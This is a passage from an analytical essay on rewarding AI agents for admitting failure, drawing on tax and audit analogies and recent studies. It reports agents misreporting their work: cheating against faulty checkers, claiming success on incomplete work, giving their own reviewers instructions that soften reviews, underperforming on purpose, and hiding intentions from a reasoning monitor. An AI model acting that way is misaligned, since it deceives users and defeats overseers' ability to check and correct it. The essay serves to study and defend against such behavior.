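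An auditor who took instructions from the company's managers would not be independent, and agents can create the same problem when they arrange their own reviews. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), an essay by Ryan Greenblatt based mostly on experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, reports that agents sometimes gave the reviewers they launched instructions that led to milder reviews. The agents' write-ups also convinced some reviewers that failed work had succeeded, occasionally even when the reviewers had been told to look for that exact kind of cheating.

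The rule on auditor independence applies only in part, because a reviewing model earns no fee and has no client to lose. It is more likely to lack independence because it shares the agent's weaknesses or relies on the agent's own account. Using a different model can help with the first problem, and giving the reviewer direct access to the records can help with the second. A customer who can check the result may also help, as Advani suggested after finding few false successes in the telecom tasks.

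An evaluator could give an agent some credit for admitting a problem, much as the American rule halves a penalty for disclosure. The evaluator can also make the admission easier, which Gomez (2026) compares with whistleblowing in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* Gomez gave eight models nine programming problems with faulty checkers, and added a tool for reporting problems, a written policy against cheating, or both.

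| What the agents had | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| The reporting tool | 15.0% |
| The policy | 9.7% |
| The policy and the reporting tool | 5.3% |

With both measures, six of the eight models stopped cheating entirely, but both Gemini models still cheated. The share of problems that agents solved barely changed. These rates may not hold for other work, because the amount of cheating varied enormously across the nine problems. Matter's experiment on missing software also found that a reporting tool, which gives an agent another option but no incentive to use it, made no difference without a rule against cheating.

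### When admission pays

Suppose an agent has failed and can either admit it or claim success. An admission scores *a*, and a false claim that the evaluator believes scores 1. The evaluator catches a false claim with probability *q*, and the agent then scores −*L*. The expected score of a false claim is:

(1 − *q*) × 1 − *q* × *L* = 1 − *q*(1 + *L*)

Admission pays better when *a* is greater than this, which means:

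*q* > (1 − *a*) ÷ (1 + *L*)

The table gives the detection rate that the evaluator has to exceed.

| Score for an admission | *L* = 0 | *L* = 1 | *L* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 0 | 100% | 50% | 20% |
| *a* = 0.2 | 80% | 40% | 16% |
| *a* = 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 10% |

An ordinary pass-or-fail test has *a* = 0 and *L* = 0, so admission can never score better than a false claim, even if the evaluator catches every false claim. With a credit of 0.2 for admission and a penalty of 4 for a caught false claim, admission scores better once the evaluator catches more than 16 percent of false claims. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) derives a condition of the same form for proposals that face random audits, with a difference in reporting costs in place of *a*.

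The same arithmetic suggests that tax penalties are weak. If a taxpayer cares only about money and faces a 20 percent penalty, an empty scheme is worth trying unless the chance of losing is above 83 percent. A 40 percent penalty lowers that threshold to 71 percent. These figures ignore fees, interest and reputation, but they assume that the penalty survives an appeal. The IRS Office of Appeals cut or removed most of the penalties it reviewed. An evaluator can set *L* much higher and be certain that it will apply.

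The condition assumes that the agent knows it has failed, that its behavior follows the expected score, that every false claim is equally likely to be detected, and that the checker never rejects a true claim. If the checker instead rejects true claims with probability *f*, an agent that has succeeded has an expected score of 1 − *f*(1 + *L*) for reporting success and *a* for denying it. Reporting success therefore scores higher only if *f* is below (1 − *a*) ÷ (1 + *L*), the same threshold that *q* has to exceed. With a heavy penalty, an evaluator can use a detector that misses many false claims, but not one that rejects many true ones. With *a* = 0.2 and *L* = 1, the threshold is 0.4, so an agent would score higher by denying its successes if it faced the judge in Im's test that rejected most of the correct runs.

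### Testing the condition in training

Li and colleagues ran the closest test of *q* and *L*. They started with small models that cheated in about a quarter of their attempts. A weaker check scored every attempt, and in programming tasks the budget allowed a stronger check on about a third of the attempts that passed. A caught cheat scored as far below an ordinary failure as a pass scored above it, which corresponds to *L* = 1.

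An ordinary failure earned no credit, so the threshold for deterring cheating was 50 percent, and random checks on a third of the passes should have left cheating worthwhile. Models under random checks still cheated in 36 to 56 percent of attempts in the last ten of 40 training steps. But when the researchers checked the tasks with the fewest passes first, cheating fell to almost nothing within about ten steps. The training method compares each attempt with others at the same task, so a cheat gets its largest boost on tasks where most attempts fail. Checking those tasks therefore removes more of the incentive to cheat than the average detection rate suggests.

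The penalty also mattered. When a caught cheat scored the same as an ordinary failure, checking the tasks with the fewest passes worked no better than checking at random.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, found that rewarding honesty too heavily can lead models to report bugs that don't exist. They asked models whether programs were correct. Answering "correct" always earned a fixed reward, even if the program had a bug. Answering "buggy" earned a reward only if the model supplied an input that made the program fail. Models generally stayed honest through training when the expected reward for a supported "buggy" answer exceeded the reward for bluffing. But when it was three times the reward for bluffing, two coding models called about half of the correct programs buggy. An evaluator that rewards admitted failure too heavily could similarly produce agents that report failure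 on work they did properly.

Expected scores at the start of training don't fully determine the result either. On a logic task, Bottman and Oblomkov set the expected reward for an honest answer slightly below that for a bluff. In one group of runs, honest answers earned the reward when a check found them valid. In another, they earned it at random, with the same average at the start. Honesty recovered to between 68 and 85 percent in all four runs with checks and collapsed in all four with random rewards. Only the checks rewarded the models for getting better at supporting an honest answer.

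### How training can produce false reports

Greenblatt's essay describes agents that skip the harder parts of a large job and then list many accomplishments without mentioning the gaps. Greenblatt calls this "apparent-success-seeking" and thinks the main cause is how developers grade tasks that are hard to check. If a grader can't see that part of the work is missing, training rewards the agent for making the work look complete.

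This account rests largely on one person's use of AI for unusually difficult tasks, and the essay gives about a 70 percent chance that the specific problems will greatly diminish within a year. But an experiment supports the mechanism. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a language model judged answers against a list of criteria. The model being trained increasingly claimed that its answers met the criteria, even when the required derivation or explanation was missing, and the judge could give these answers high scores. To measure the effect, the researchers regraded such answers with a judge that had to quote supporting text for each criterion. Auditors follow much the same rule when they refuse to accept managers' statements in place of other evidence.

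The results are different when the reward ignores what a model says about its work. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained the same small model 20 times on arithmetic puzzles and rewarded only correct solutions. The models solved between 34 and 49 percent of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26 to 90 percent. Even tiny rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic could change how often a model admitted failure. Ten of the 20 models admitted failure more often than the starting model and ten less often, so the training changed honesty in no consistent direction. Because honesty depended largely on chance, a developer can't infer it from a stable success rate.

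A model might also learn to do whatever it thinks the grader will reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during training. They trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed those preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a task.

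| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version's behavior depended much more on what it had learned about the grader. This test is the nearest equivalent to the tax courts' purpose condition, because it examines whether the model would have acted differently under a different reward. However, these versions had no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

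*models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, a reply to Greenblatt on the forum LessWrong, argues that the problems Greenblatt describes look more like reflexes than attempts to earn a reward. The behavior persists even when the user makes clear that they don't want it. If that is right, the incentive condition describes which habits training will strengthen, and an agent already in use may not respond to new incentives at all.

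### Confessions

OpenAI has tried rewarding honesty separately. Its *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that first answers the user normally. A system message then asks for a confession, in which it lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone, and that score never affects the reward for the answer. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, OpenAI applied this training 25 percent of the time.

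In the incentive condition, an agent that admits failure gives up the chance of scoring 1, whereas a model that confesses keeps whatever its answer earned. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares confession to an anonymous tip line where a model can turn itself in, collect a reward and keep its gains. Tax disclosure is less generous, since the taxpayer still owes the tax.

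They argue that this can work even if the judge is easy to fool. If a false confession fools the judge half the time, honesty is still the better strategy as long as the judge confirms a true confession more than half the time. That seems achievable, because a model that rigged a test can show exactly how it did so.

An experiment with a deliberately weak judge supports the argument. A model had to write sentences with a set number of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to fool the judge by writing false word counts after its sentences. The same judge graded the model's confessions, yet by the end of training the model confessed to nearly all of its failures.

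Across tests designed to provoke misbehavior, OpenAI reports a 4.4 percent chance that the model broke an instruction and didn't confess. As worded, this is a share of all answers rather than of violations. If the model had misbehaved in 20 percent of cases, it would have failed to confess 22 percent of its violations. OpenAI attributes most of these failures to confusion and calls the work a limited-scale proof of concept.

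In the follow-up, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. The trained model more often said that its bad behavior had broken an instruction, while the untrained model had often said it was unsure. That change could reflect a more thorough review as much as greater honesty. Results appeared to get worse on a test for deliberate underperformance, but most of the misses were borderline. In those cases, the model admitted giving wrong answers but not that it had done so to avoid a stated consequence of scoring well. In many cases, a monitor did worse with the confession than with the model's recorded reasoning.

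Asking agents can sometimes work without special training, as it did for Ghosh. But the agents in OverclaimBench also had to describe the scope of their reviews, and most of those that had skipped files gave misleading answers. The results may differ because Ghosh's agents had to recall one special case in a short program, while the others had to work out which of many files they had never opened.

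Confessions also don't correct the original answer. A customer who never sees the confession still believes the refund was made. If a developer punished an agent for behavior it confessed to, the agent would again have an incentive to hide it, and ML Safety Newsletter warns that confessions could then become less reliable.

### Where the analogy fails

Taxpayers can fairly demand to know the rules in advance, because a wrong guess costs them money. Evaluators don't owe agents the same notice, so they can keep tests secret, add new ones and rescore old runs. The task instructions still need to be clear, because a hidden requirement can cause good work to fail and make the results unreliable.

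Notice can be useful even when nobody owes it. On 60 impossible tasks, one added sentence greatly reduced the number of times Sonnet cheated in Ghosh's study:

| Added to the instructions | Tasks with cheating (of 60) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the transcript | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Don't write special cases for the tests | 1 |

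Sonnet still passed about as many of the solvable tasks. A company that wants good work should probably include such a notice, but a researcher studying how an agent behaves when it doesn't expect a check should leave it out.

A legislature's purpose also differs from a user's. The members of Congress who vote for a law may want different things from it, and a judge can't ask them what they meant by a gap between two effective dates, while an agent can often ask its user. When it can't, it may have less to go on than a court, because a one-line request comes with no committee reports or earlier cases.

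An agent's relationship to its user also differs from a taxpayer's relationship to the government. Taxpayers may arrange their affairs to pay as little as the law permits, so courts have to protect some literal compliance. An agent works for its user and has no comparable right to exploit a badly worded request. Agency law fits this relationship better. Kolt gives the example of an agent told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website, and asks what unstated limits apply and when the agent should seek consent. But Kolt doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work as well on systems that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret. An agent has no money to forfeit, so once training ends, the loss *L* falls on the people who built or used it.

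The most serious difference is that training changes the agent. Companies also adapt to rules, as they did with the old lease thresholds, but a model in training can make thousands of attempts against the same checker. Ghosh cites an experiment in which a monitor that read a model's reasoning caught 95 percent of two kinds of cheating, compared with 60 percent for a monitor that saw only its actions and outputs. After too much training against the reasoning monitor, the model learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating.

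If a detector catches fewer false reports, agents may therefore have become more honest, or they may have learned what it misses. To tell which, a developer has to keep some checks out of training and use them to measure how many false reports remain. The developer also has to use these checks to measure *q*, the detection rate in the incentive condition, again after training, because the earlier rate may then be far too high.
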